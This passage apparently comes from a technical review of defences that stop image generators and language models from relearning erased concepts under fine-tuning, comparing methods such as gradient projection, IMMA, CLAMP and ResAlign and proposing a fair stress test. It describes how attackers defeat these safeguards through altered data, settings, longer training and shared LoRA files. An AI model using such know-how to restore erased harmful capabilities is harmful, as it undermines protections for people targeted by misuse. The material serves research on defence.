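None of these defences rehearses a curriculum. IMMA's simulated attack is one step long, so it has no order, and ResAlign draws its data at random. To prepare for an attacker who chooses the order $\rho$ of $K$ sets of training pictures, a developer would have to solve

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\rho\; H(\theta_K), \qquad \theta_k = \text{Train}(\theta_{k-1};\,\mathcal{D}_{\rho(k)}), \qquad \theta_0 = \theta$$

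together with the usual term for preserving other abilities. In each round she would simulate several orders, find the most damaging one and adjust the released weights against it.

Order has no effect to first order in the step size. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients on two batches and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the second derivatives, swapping two steps of size $s$ changes the final weights by about

$$s^2\,(H_2g_1 - H_1g_2)$$

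*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes how an attacker who controls only the order of the batches can use such second-order effects to disrupt training. Restoring an erased concept is a different goal, and the approximation becomes inaccurate over long training stages, so the formula can't predict how much a curriculum would help.

ResAlign's training times give a rough estimate of how long training would take if it simulated fine-tuning in several stages. Each extra simulated run per round adds about 7.6 minutes to the total. Trying all six orders of three stages means 18 simulated stages per round, which would bring the total to just under three hours if each stage is as long as one of ResAlign's present runs. With ten stages, trying every order would take more than 500 years. A developer could instead build the order one stage at a time, always choosing whichever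 subject does the most damage next. That would take 55 simulated stages and between seven and eight hours. However, this search would tend to choose the erased concept first, and so miss a curriculum in which harmless early stages add to the damage only later.

The Moreau envelope would also need changing. In its present form it treats the whole run as the minimum of one loss, so the order affects the gradient only through the place where the run ends. Applying it to each stage separately would give

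$$\frac{\partial\theta_K}{\partial\theta_0} = (I+\gamma H_K)^{-1}\cdots(I+\gamma H_1)^{-1}$$

where $H_k$ now belongs to stage $k$. The developer would have to store the weights at the end of each stage and solve $K$ equations instead of one, which is feasible for three stages.

No published defence for image generators appears to use an adversarially chosen order of training data in its inner loop. Li and colleagues tested a finished ResAlign model with a staged attack, fine-tuning it on harmless pictures and then on increasingly explicit ones. This restored more of the erased content than training on any single dataset, but restoration rose substantially only in the last stage, on the most explicit pictures. Like George and colleagues, they did not report a run in shuffled order.

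Since the content of the pictures seems to matter more than their order, a developer might do better to search first for the worst case among data, methods and settings. ResAlign already simulates three runs per round and averages their gradients. Using only the gradient from the most damaging run would need no extra simulations, but training would probably become less stable and the search would still cover only the runs in the pool.

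## Restricting the directions in which weights can move

A developer can control where erasure changes the weights, or how far the weights end up from their original values, instead of simulating an attacker.

### Projected gradient unlearning

If a layer multiplies its input $r$ by a matrix $W$, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient for the weights is

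$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \delta_i r_i^{\top}$$

A training step therefore changes the weights only along inputs that the training data produced. Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, used this to make image classifiers forget some pictures without damaging the rest. They recorded each layer's inputs for the data they wanted to keep, found the main directions among those inputs, and removed these directions from every unlearning step. If $P$ is the projection onto the protected directions, the step uses

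$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\perp} = \nabla_W\mathcal{L} - (\nabla_W\mathcal{L})\,P$$

The step does not change the output for an input that lies entirely in the protected directions. The aim was to protect retained knowledge, not to resist relearning.

Aladawi and colleagues turned this into a way of hardening image generators after erasure:

1. The developer picks reference concepts that look like the erased one. For golf balls, these include ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs.
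2. She runs the erased model on prompts for these concepts and records the inputs to its linear and convolutional layers.
3. For each layer, she finds the main directions among the inputs and keeps enough of them to cover a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total variation.
4. She trains the model for 100 more steps, removing those directions from each gradient. ESD models continue with ESD's loss, while UCE and Receler models train on the reference concepts with the ordinary loss.

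Suppose a layer has two inputs, which are (1, 0) for pearls and (0.8, 0.6) for golf balls. An ordinary erasure step moves the weights along (0.8, 0.6). Removing the pearl direction from that step leaves (0, 0.6), the component that distinguishes golf balls from pearls. The output for pearls then stays the same, while the output for golf balls changes 0.36 times as much as it would with the ordinary step.

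### Van Gogh stays away, golf balls come back later

The table shows when each concept revived in a ten-stage curriculum of related subjects, and the highest recognition rate along the way.

| Erased model | Concept | Without hardening | With hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Van Gogh's style | stage 6, 71.4% | none, 28.6% |
| ESD-u | Golf balls | stage 1, 75.0% | stage 4, 40.0% |
| ESD-x | Van Gogh's style | none, 19% | none, 14% |
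| ESD-x | Golf balls | stage 4, 55.0% | stage 4 |
| UCE | Van Gogh's style | none, 24% | none, 14% |
| Receler | Golf balls | none, 20% | none, 25% |

Hardening took about 6 minutes and 12 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 2 hours for meta-unlearning. It protected the erasure of Van Gogh better than meta-unlearning did, but the erasure of golf balls less well. The 28.6% peak for Van Gogh is barely below the 30% needed for a revival, but the fall from 71.4% is large whatever the threshold. Receler's rise probably means little, since it may amount to two images. The golf ball rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 images.

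These are also the best results from several values of $\gamma$. Van Gogh's style stayed erased with $\gamma$ at 0.5 or 0.7 but returned at stage 8 with 0.3 or 0.9. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that too high a value leaves too few directions for the hardening itself. The best result for golf balls came at 0.9. At the recommended default of 0.7, they returned at stage 3.

Unhardened ESD-x did about as well as the hardened ESD-u model. Golf balls revived at the same stage, and Van Gogh's style had a lower peak. The hardening may work in a similar way to ESD-x, because it seems to train the cross-attention layers, which ESD-x edits and ESD-u does not. The main results also don't include a run with the same 100 extra steps but no projection, so some of the benefit for ESD-u could come from more ESD training.

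For ESD-x, golf balls returned at stage 4 with every value of $\gamma$ and both kinds of reference concept. Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to the erasure method, which breaks the link between the words and the picture but leaves the visual knowledge in place, so fine-tuning only has to restore the link.

### Pearls or tennis balls

In the ESD-u model, things that look like golf balls delayed revival to stage 4, while tennis balls, soccer balls and basketballs delayed it only to stage 2. The lookalikes did better at all four values of $\gamma$.

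Aladawi and colleagues explain that the layers respond to shape, colour and texture rather than to category. An egg is white, smooth and rounded, so its layer inputs overlap with those for a golf ball. A basketball is in the same category as a golf ball but has a different colour and surface. Directions from eggs and pearls therefore cover more of what the model uses to draw a golf ball than directions from basketballs do.

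This explains why the two reference sets give different directions, but not why covering the golf ball's directions should help, since the method keeps the hardening out of them. Perhaps the projection pushes the hardening into details such as dimples, which few other pictures share and later training rarely affects. In that case the best reference concepts might be those that resemble the later fine-tuning data, whether or not they resemble golf balls. One erased object is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

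### Can later fine-tuning undo the erasure?

Aladawi and colleagues write that their method "ensures that subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the achieved erasure", but their own golf ball results contradict this. They justify the claim by describing the projection of gradients during later fine-tuning, but their algorithm projects gradients only during the developer's own 100 steps. After release, an adversary can fine-tune the model without projecting her gradients.

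In the example with two inputs, she trains on golf balls and moves the weights along the full vector (0.8, 0.6). With the same error and step size, one of her steps changes the golf ball output nearly three times as much as one hardening step did. The mathematical guarantee covers only the hardening's effect on the reference concepts, not golf balls or later training.

The hardening can still survive harmless fine-tuning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens in language models. Training barely moves weights whose inputs are inactive on the new data, so an edit to weights that only the forgotten material activates survives training on anything else. In the example, pearl pictures can't change the second weight, which contains the hardening. But they can change the first weight, which also contributes to golf balls, so even harmless training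 may partly compensate for the edit.

This protection weakens when the attacker has the forgotten material, because that material activates the edited weights again. Chen and colleagues pruned such weights from one language model and then trained it further. The score for extracting forgotten text rose by 0.024 after training on retained data alone, and by 0.049 when the training also included forgotten data.

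A company that runs a fine-tuning service could enforce the projection by applying it to every customer's updates. It would need to protect the directions that golf balls themselves activate, which would make it harder for customers to teach the model anything else that relies on those directions.

### Which changes are hard to repair?

Work on language models suggests that the direction of the developer's updates also affects how easily an attacker can undo them. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Most of the update had gone into features that the two facts share. An attacker's data contains those features too, so training on other facts can repair them and restore the fact about Paris.

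Their method finds the directions that the unlearning texts share, in both activations and gradients, and removes them from each update. Across 50 unlearning runs with varying outcomes, they also found that forgetting survived a later attack when it had raised the loss on retained text by less than 0.1%, while most forgetting that raised the loss further was reversible. This supports the idea that erased concepts return in image generators because fine-tuning repairs collateral damage, although nobody has tested the 0.1% threshold on image generators.

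Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, estimate how fast training reverses a change along a given direction. If the model's activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ in direction $k$, the share reversed after $T$ steps is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. When $cT = 3$, training has reversed 95% of a change along a direction with variance 1, but only 3% along one with variance 0.01. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the unlearning loss. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions for one unlearning method. The original model scored 57.6%.

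| Restriction | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Dominant directions removed from the loss | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Common directions removed from the updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Changing the loss alone hardly helped. Sondej and Yang's projection, in the third row, accounted for most of the improvement, and combining the two worked best. The attacker in these tests could train in any direction, so restricting only the developer's updates can slow down an unrestricted attacker. It is therefore plausible that the projection delays the return of golf balls, but the attacker here trained on other facts from the same category, not the facts under test.

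*Erased but Recoverable* describes a related restriction for image generators that keeps 30 stable attention heads out of the erasure. Li and colleagues compared it with ResAlign on two fine-tuning methods they had not used to choose the heads. The erased object appeared in 4% of images after either method, compared with 14% and 12% for ResAlign. With prompts optimised as attacks, the rates were 20% and 18%, compared with 48% for ResAlign after either method. But most of the gap on those prompts existed before fine-tuning, when the rate was 10% with the restriction and 36% with ResAlign.

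### Moving far from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues control distance instead of direction. Because forgotten pictures had come back most easily when unlearning barely moved the weights, one of their defences for image classifiers rewards distance from the original weights $\theta^*$ while training on the retained pictures:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|$$

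Another defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the model by training on the retained pictures. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, even when the attacker's data included some of the forgotten pictures. A third, which raises the loss at the point halfway between the old and new weights, was less effective. The simulated-attack method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* added no resistance in this setting.

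The most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy. The unlearning took 100 passes through the data, against 300 for the original training, although a single pass gave an advantage over other methods. Siddiqui and colleagues tested only small classifiers. For an image generator, even one pass would take a lot of computation.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where the most resistant of three methods also changed the weights the most. But distance alone can't protect a model, because in many networks doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's moves the weights a long way without changing any output.

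Chen and colleagues compared distance with a score based on which weights had moved, to see which better predicted recovery. The score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data. Across 30 usable language models, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for the score and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Without the models from their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The pruning also lowered one model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 78.8% to 66.8%.

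UCE's resistance to harmless fine-tuning, despite its small edit, also fits this account better than a simple rule about distance.

### Maximising the delay before relearning

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* measures how long an erased model takes to relearn and tries to increase that time. If $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error on the forgotten data after $t$ relearning steps, and $\Phi^*$ is the error when relearning has finished, the delay is approximately

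$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^*\big]$$

This adds up the remaining error at each step, so it depends on both the starting error and how slowly the error falls. A model with a longer "delay" can therefore recover faster. If the remaining error starts at 4 and halves at every step, the delay is 8, and the model takes 6 steps to get below 0.1. If the error starts at 1 and falls by 20% at every step, the delay is 5, but the model takes 11 steps to get below 0.1.

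For plain gradient descent on a convex loss, the delay has an upper limit: the starting error multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. The method tries to raise both factors. It increases the loss on the forgotten data and mixes fresh random weights into the model at each step:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

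With $\alpha = 0.999$, the mixing alone would shrink the original weights' contribution to 37% after 1,000 steps. Meanwhile, training on retained data has to preserve the useful abilities. Raising an upper limit doesn't guarantee a longer delay, but in image classifiers the method achieved both long delays and good accuracy.

On Stable Diffusion, adding both parts of the method shortened the delay, from 538.0 to 517.2 for ESD and from 530.4 to 506.5 for SalUn. The paper acknowledges that the models became more susceptible to relearning, although its abstract claims resistance in image generation too. Adding only the random weights to ESD improved suppression of the concept before relearning, nearly halving the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but it also made the model slightly easier to retrain, shortening the delay.

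The paper suggests that the optimiser explains the reversal. Its theory assumes plain gradient descent, but the Stable Diffusion test used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and can partly compensate for uneven curvature. Attackers can also use Adam, so a defence that depends on them using plain gradient descent does little to stop them.

### When later deletions undo earlier ones

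Developers can also reverse an erasure by making further deletions. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted 300 individual pictures one after another from a generator of faces. With EraseDiff, 53.9% of the pictures that the model had initially forgotten were recoverable again at the end, compared with 7.9% with SISS, a method designed for deleting single pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, after 30 deletions, the rates were 31.3% with EraseDiff and 22.5% with SISS. The later deletions did not reuse the earlier pictures, so this resembles resurgence after harmless fine-tuning, although it concerns memorised pictures rather than whole concepts.

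Deleted pictures were more likely to return if the model could still easily denoise slightly altered versions of them. Kim and colleagues therefore search for the altered version that the model denoises best and delete that instead. In one test with 200 deletions, this lowered the share that returned from 5.5% to 2.5%, while deleting a randomly altered version raised it to 23.7%.

The developer controls every update here, so she could ensure that a projection would apply to all of them. She could store the main directions that each deleted picture activates, without keeping the picture itself, and remove those directions from later updates. Hoang and colleagues designed their projection for repeated deletions, but used it to protect the retained data rather than the earlier deletions.

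## Do the defences hold against attackers they did not rehearse?

A developer who says her model resists relearning may be making any of three claims. Let $C_a(\theta)$ be the money or computing time that attack $a$ needs to make a model with weights $\theta$ draw golf balls that pass the detection thresholds, while still drawing everything else well.

- The defence slows a named attack, so that $C_a(\theta_{\text{defended}}) > C_a(\theta_{\text{erased}})$ for that attack. To support this, she has to run the attack several times on the defended model and on an erased model without the defence.
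- The defence raises the cost of every attack above some budget $B$, so that $\min_a C_a(\theta_{\text{defended}}) > B$. This calls for a search across data, methods and settings by people who are trying to break the defence and know how it works. One cheap success refutes the claim, while repeated failures only make it more believable.
- The defence prevents recovery at any cost. No experiment can establish this, so she would need a proof.

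A defence can slow attackers without guaranteeing resistance for a fixed number of steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retested the simulated-attack method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* on a language model with eight billion weights. With one training setting, the model had relearned almost nothing after 510 steps. With another, it reached the target score in about 66. A model treated with an ordinary unlearning method needed 120 and 20 steps respectively, so the defence slowed both attacks at least threefold.

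The third claim is probably unattainable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make harmful fine-tuning laborious. Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit for the broad class of defences that make training converge slowly. An attacker who understands such a defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, though the resources needed grow in proportion to the model's size. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the network, and it doesn't obviously apply to a model that never learned the concept.

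A more realistic version of the third claim is that the concept has been removed, but even then the model can relearn it with a finite amount of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to exclude a field of hazardous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) from that field, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. There is much less to learn about a golf ball than about a field of biology, so an image generator trained without golf balls could relearn them with far less fine-tuning.

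### Changing one part of the attack

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* tested how well IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CONDNUM work when the real attack differs from the rehearsed one. CLAMP aims to resist thousands of training steps by changing how training proceeds. CONDNUM changes a classifier's features so that a new last layer learns the protected task slowly.

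Researchers tested IMMA, MIMA and CLAMP on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the styles of Van Gogh and other artists. They also tested CONDNUM and CLAMP on an image classifier, and CLAMP on three small language models. They then changed the attacker's data, training settings or starting weights, but kept the rest of the attack as the defender had rehearsed it.

They measured protection by how much worse the immunised model learned the style. If $U$ is the resemblance to the artist's style after fine-tuning, the similarity gap ratio is

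$$\text{SGR} = 100 \times \frac{U_{\text{without}} - U_{\text{with}}}{U_{\text{without}}}$$

where "with" and "without" refer to immunisation. The score is an average over three measures of resemblance, which behave differently. For Van Gogh and IMMA under the rehearsed attack, one measure fell from 0.488 to 0.352, a ratio of about 28, and CLIP similarity fell from 0.830 to 0.800, a ratio of about 4. Unrelated pictures also get fairly high CLIP scores, so an SGR of 20 can mean a visible loss of style, and 100 is not a realistic target.

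The next table gives averages over five artists, or over four groups of artists for MIMA. Each column after the first shows one kind of change, at the largest size used in the main tests.

| Defence | Rehearsed attack | Different data | Different settings | Altered starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | 8.2 | −5.3 | not tested |

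Every kind of change weakened IMMA and CLAMP for all five artists. The figures vary a good deal between repeated runs, but a pattern this uniform is unlikely to be due to chance. The negative figure for MIMA means the immunised models learned the styles better than the unimmunised models did.

With different settings, the immunised models' resemblance scores rose in every case, by between 0.038 and 0.209, so the attacker did get a better imitation. Damage to the non-immunised model does not explain the falling ratio, because that model's scores moved by at most 0.024.

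The study attributes these failures to overfitting, meaning that the defences were fitted to one particular attack. Its follow-up experiment suggests that overfitting is only part of the reason. The experimenters immunised models again, this time rehearsing the changed training setting that the attacker would use. If overfitting were the whole problem, this should have improved protection, but protection fell. Averaged over the artists, IMMA's protection against that attack was 6.0, compared with 6.8 when the defender had rehearsed the original setting, and CLAMP's was 14.7, compared with 20.6. Perhaps some attacks are stronger, and these methods can't resist them even when the defender rehearses them.

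Another follow-up rehearsed IMMA on more varied data, but the protection still fell by about half when the attacker's data changed. This result is less informative because the added variety did not include the kind the attacker used.

The defences do not reliably protect against attacks they did not rehearse, but they can still offer some protection. For the style of Kelly McKernan, CLAMP's protection fell from 37.2 against the rehearsed attack to 31.9 with different data and 23.8 with different settings. On classifiers, altered data reduced CONDNUM's protection from 21.0 to −2.3 for recognising car models, but only from 35.6 to 26.6 for another set of vehicle photographs.

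Much of CLAMP's apparent success on language models, where the results look most dramatic, came from facing a weak attack. After the rehearsed attack, the models protected by CLAMP gave harmful answers to at most 5% of requests. With altered data, the range was 60% to 82%. But the rehearsed attack hardly worked on undefended models either. In one case, the rate was 1.2% with CLAMP and, judging by the reported ratio, roughly 6% without it. With altered data, the rates were 59.8% with CLAMP and 57.8% without it.

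Altering the starting weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged was enough to weaken the protection, so the starting point matters. A harmless first stage of training could therefore also help an attacker get round a defence, but it changes the weights in a different way and might not have the same effect.

The study's four defences did not include Meta-unlearning, ResAlign or GIFT. ResAlign rehearses a range of data, methods and settings, so it might hold up better against a change in any one of them. The study also compares models after a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't show how much more training an attacker would need. It mostly changed one part of the attack at a time, and a real attacker who combined several changes might do better still.

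### Training for longer

An attacker can also continue the rehearsed attack for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for language models. It surveys fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and divides them into two groups. "Anchoring" defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while self-destruction defences let it learn but try to make the model useless in the process.

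They argue that all fifteen defences share a weakness, because each is designed around limited assumptions about the attacker. Some train the model to stay safe under small disturbances to its weights or activations. Others scramble the features the model has at the time, simulate a short attack, or make harmful learning conflict with useful abilities. Nothing maintains these protections after release. An attacker who trains the model for long enough can move its weights outside the region the defender prepared for, or continue past the length of attack the defender planned for.

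To test this, the team applied six of the defences to four language models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three learning rates, for 72 runs in all, and compared the results with the same attacks on undefended models. A separate model graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and 600 test questions measured general ability.

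Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. This alone is weak evidence that the defences failed, since the smallest rise was only 0.022. Comparing defended and undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences had made practically no difference by then.

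Some attacks made the model more harmful but also less accurate on the general questions. A Zephyr model with CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, went from 0.028 to 0.521 in harmfulness, while its accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with VAA, an anchoring defence, fell further, from 45.5% to 25.5%. Its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, so the attacker ended up with a much less accurate model that had also lost some of its harmfulness. Other attacks did not reduce accuracy. A Llama-2 model with Vaccine, another anchoring defence, became far more harmful while its accuracy rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

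VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception, as harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. But that model began with an accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one, so the defence had already made it much less useful. Zloczower and colleagues note that this defence might also fail under a longer attack than any they ran.

Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, because they did not measure when the weights left the region that each defence covers. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Some of these defences may have caused little delay, in which case attackers hardly needed to train longer to defeat them. Each run also used a single random seed.

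### What carries over to image generators

Image generators have the same imbalance between developer and attacker, because the developer commits to one set of weights and the attacker then decides how long to train. The defences are also similar. IMMA, ResAlign and meta-unlearning all simulate short attacks. Meta-unlearning also makes the gradients for forgotten and retained material conflict, and GIFT scrambles internal features.

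Training a language model for 3,375 steps has no fixed equivalent for Stable Diffusion, because a step on text and a step on pictures take different amounts of work. Most of the six defences are designed to suppress harmful answers that the model still knows, and they aim to preserve its habit of refusing. Erasure is supposed to remove the ability itself, and where it succeeds, further training should have less to bring back. However, ESD and UCE mostly seem to suppress concepts, so this difference may not help them much.

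Meta-unlearned image generators kept recovering nudity throughout the 300 steps for which Gao and colleagues trained them. In the longest attacks, Yuan and colleagues took small erased models that draw ten classes of object and fine-tuned them for 60,000 steps on material without the erased concept. They recorded the highest recognition rate reached during each attack, and the table gives their results for automobiles. None of the models had a defence that simulated an attack, and none drew recognisable automobiles before being attacked. DiMUM, the team's own erasure method, teaches the model to draw something else whenever it receives the erased label.

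| Erasure | Steps of erasure | Attack with retained pictures | Attack with unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 10,000 | 74.7% | 45.2% |
| SalUn | 20,000 | 37.3% | 13.5% |
| DiMUM | 10,000 | 41.4% | 25.9% |
| DiMUM | 20,000 | 3.2% | 0.7% |

Longer erasure helped both methods a great deal. In a separate test on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, increasing erasure from 1,000 to 5,000 steps cut recognition of Van Gogh's style after the attack from 78% to 9% for SalUn, but only from 100% to 91% for ESD. A budget therefore has to account for the developer's effort as well as the attacker's.

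Unseen pictures were the weaker attack here, but data that differed from the rehearsal was the stronger attack against immunised models. These results are compatible because an attack on a plain erasure works by pulling the model back towards its old solution, and the retained pictures do this best. An immunised model has also learned to resist particular data, so different data can work better against it. A tester can't assume which kind of data will make the stronger attack.

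### The case for a defence that can fail

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", with no adversary, from a "security regime", in which someone is trying to defeat the defence. The two 2026 studies of failed defences provide little evidence about the safety regime. The potter who fine-tunes on her bowls isn't looking for a weak point, and she cares about how often golf balls come back in ordinary use. ResAlign kept that rate low in its developers' tests, and the failures of IMMA and CLAMP under hostile fine-tuning don't contradict this.

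A defence can also make an attack harder without being secure. Rosati and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 models from which ESD had erased nudity. Afterwards, a detector found only 10% less nudity than with the unerased model when there was no defence, but 63% less with IMMA. In the same experiments, IMMA gave little protection against restoring Van Gogh's style, which returned within ten passes through the training data.

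How much such delays matter depends on how much time and money the attack takes. Liu and Zhang restored the erased concept of a cassette player in around five minutes, so an attack slowed tenfold would still take less than an hour. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the training pictures could be a bigger obstacle for some concepts, though not for something as common as golf balls.

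A modest defence looks most useful against casual misuse. Someone who follows a standard tutorial with its default settings is running something close to the rehearsed attack, which these defences handle best, and may give up if it fails. But one skilled attacker can restore the concept and share the result as a small LoRA file, which everyone else can then download. Casper and colleagues point out that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Deterrence therefore works best for concepts that few people want to restore, or where nobody is likely to share the result.

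### A fair test

Published results are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026), a testing toolkit for language models, was built to address this problem and found current defences "largely unsuccessful under systematic stress testing". According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples, while tests by other teams find that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps.

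For an image generator, a fair test would start with a harmless target such as golf balls and three models: an erased one, the same one with the defence added, and a control that had never trained on golf balls. The developer would fix the weights before the testers chose their attacks. The testers would then vary the following:

- **Budget.** They would keep training until recognition of golf balls levelled off, and record it throughout. Zloczower and colleagues cite a useful check from research on hostile inputs, which is to double the attacker's effort and see whether success rises. If it does, the test was too short. The settings need tuning again for each budget, since the best short attack is not just the beginning of a long one.
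- **Data.** Some golf ball pictures should come from sources that the developer never used, and some from the same sources as hers. Harmless sets belong in the test too, with and without material from the retain set.
- **Method.** The attacks should include full fine-tuning, LoRA and at least one personalisation method, with as much effort spent on tuning them for the erased model as for the defended one. Some should start from altered weights.
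- **Order.** Besides the near-to-far, far-to-near and shuffled runs that would isolate the effect of a curriculum, the testers need one with a harmless stage before the golf balls. Zloczower and colleagues kept the order fixed, so their results can't show whether a curriculum would have done more damage.

The score should compare the best attack on each model, which need not be the same attack:

$$R = \frac{\min_a C_a(\theta_{\text{defended}})}{\min_a C_a(\theta_{\text{erased}})}$$

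Suppose attack A takes 60 steps on the erased model and 600 on the defended one, while attack B takes 50 and 75. Attack A alone would suggest a tenfold slowdown, but B is faster on both models, so $R$ is 75 / 50 = 1.5. Dividing 75 by the number of steps the control needs gives $r$, the ratio that separates suppression from removal, except that the attacker can now use the best method for each model.

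The testers also need image quality and recognition of other objects at every checkpoint, since $C_a$ counts only attacks that leave the model useful.

They would then fine-tune all three models on pottery and on golf clubs, to check for resurgence and for the harm to honest users that Aladawi and colleagues expect from self-destruction. These checks would also catch defences that work by blocking all fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues built a defence that, when made strong enough, defeated every standard optimiser they tried. It would look nearly perfect on attack tests alone, but it also prevents harmless fine-tuning.

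Most of these tests need little computing time. Four methods, three sets of pictures, four orders and three repeats make 144 runs for each model, or 432 for all three. At an hour each, that is about 0.3% of the computing time needed to retrain Stable Diffusion. The control needs far more, because it requires a model trained without golf balls. Testers could run the full comparison on a generator small enough to train both with and without golf balls, and run everything except the control on Stable Diffusion or FLUX.

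## Keeping the concept out, and controls beyond the weights

A developer can remove pictures of golf balls from the training data instead of erasing golf balls from a finished model. Harmless fine-tuning then has no erased concept to restore, and an adversary has to teach it to the model from the beginning.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web pictures with little filtering. Before training Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, it used an automatic filter to remove sexual content from the training data. Some users complained that the new model was useless for explicit images and also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles.

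Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted the fine-tuned versions of each model generation on Civitai, a model-sharing site, to see how use changed. They treat adult content in general as a rough proxy for fake sexual images of real people.

| Base model | Sexual content filtered out | Fine-tuned models tagged as adult | Ratio of adult to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
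| Stable Diffusion 1.x | no | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | yes | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 2.x has about 1/200 as many adult models as version 1.x but, calculating from the ratios, it also has only about 1/80 as many models of other kinds (roughly 930, compared with 75,700). Most of the gap is therefore due to how few people adapted version 2.x for any purpose. The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity, but Kamachee and colleagues note that changes in architecture and taste may also have contributed.

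### Changing only the training data

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence from a controlled experiment in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image generator several times on about eight million pictures, changing the share of unsafe ones each time. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, nine tenths of them from prompts designed to produce unsafe images.

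| Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe images, all prompts | Unsafe images, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% |

Filtering made a difference only when the prompts asked for unsafe images. It did not measurably reduce image quality. The share of unsafe images in the dataset mattered more than their number. When the same 96,000 images made up 9.6% of a smaller dataset instead of 1.2% of the full one, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

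Pictures that the filter missed explain little of the remaining 16.6%, since removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues think the model assembles unsafe scenes from harmless parts. This is easy for broad categories, since a model that can draw a house and a bonfire can probably draw a house on fire. Filtering had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, which depend more on specific visual knowledge.

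Fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures then raised the cleanest model's rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. Resurgence is an unlikely explanation, because the filter had left the model almost nothing to recover. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model generally more capable and realistic. Other teams had no filtered model for comparison, so the same effect could explain part of the rise they saw after fine-tuning models with unsafe content erased on harmless images. Filtering still helped after fine-tuning, but its advantage over the most contaminated dataset shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

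### Combining old concepts and teaching new ones

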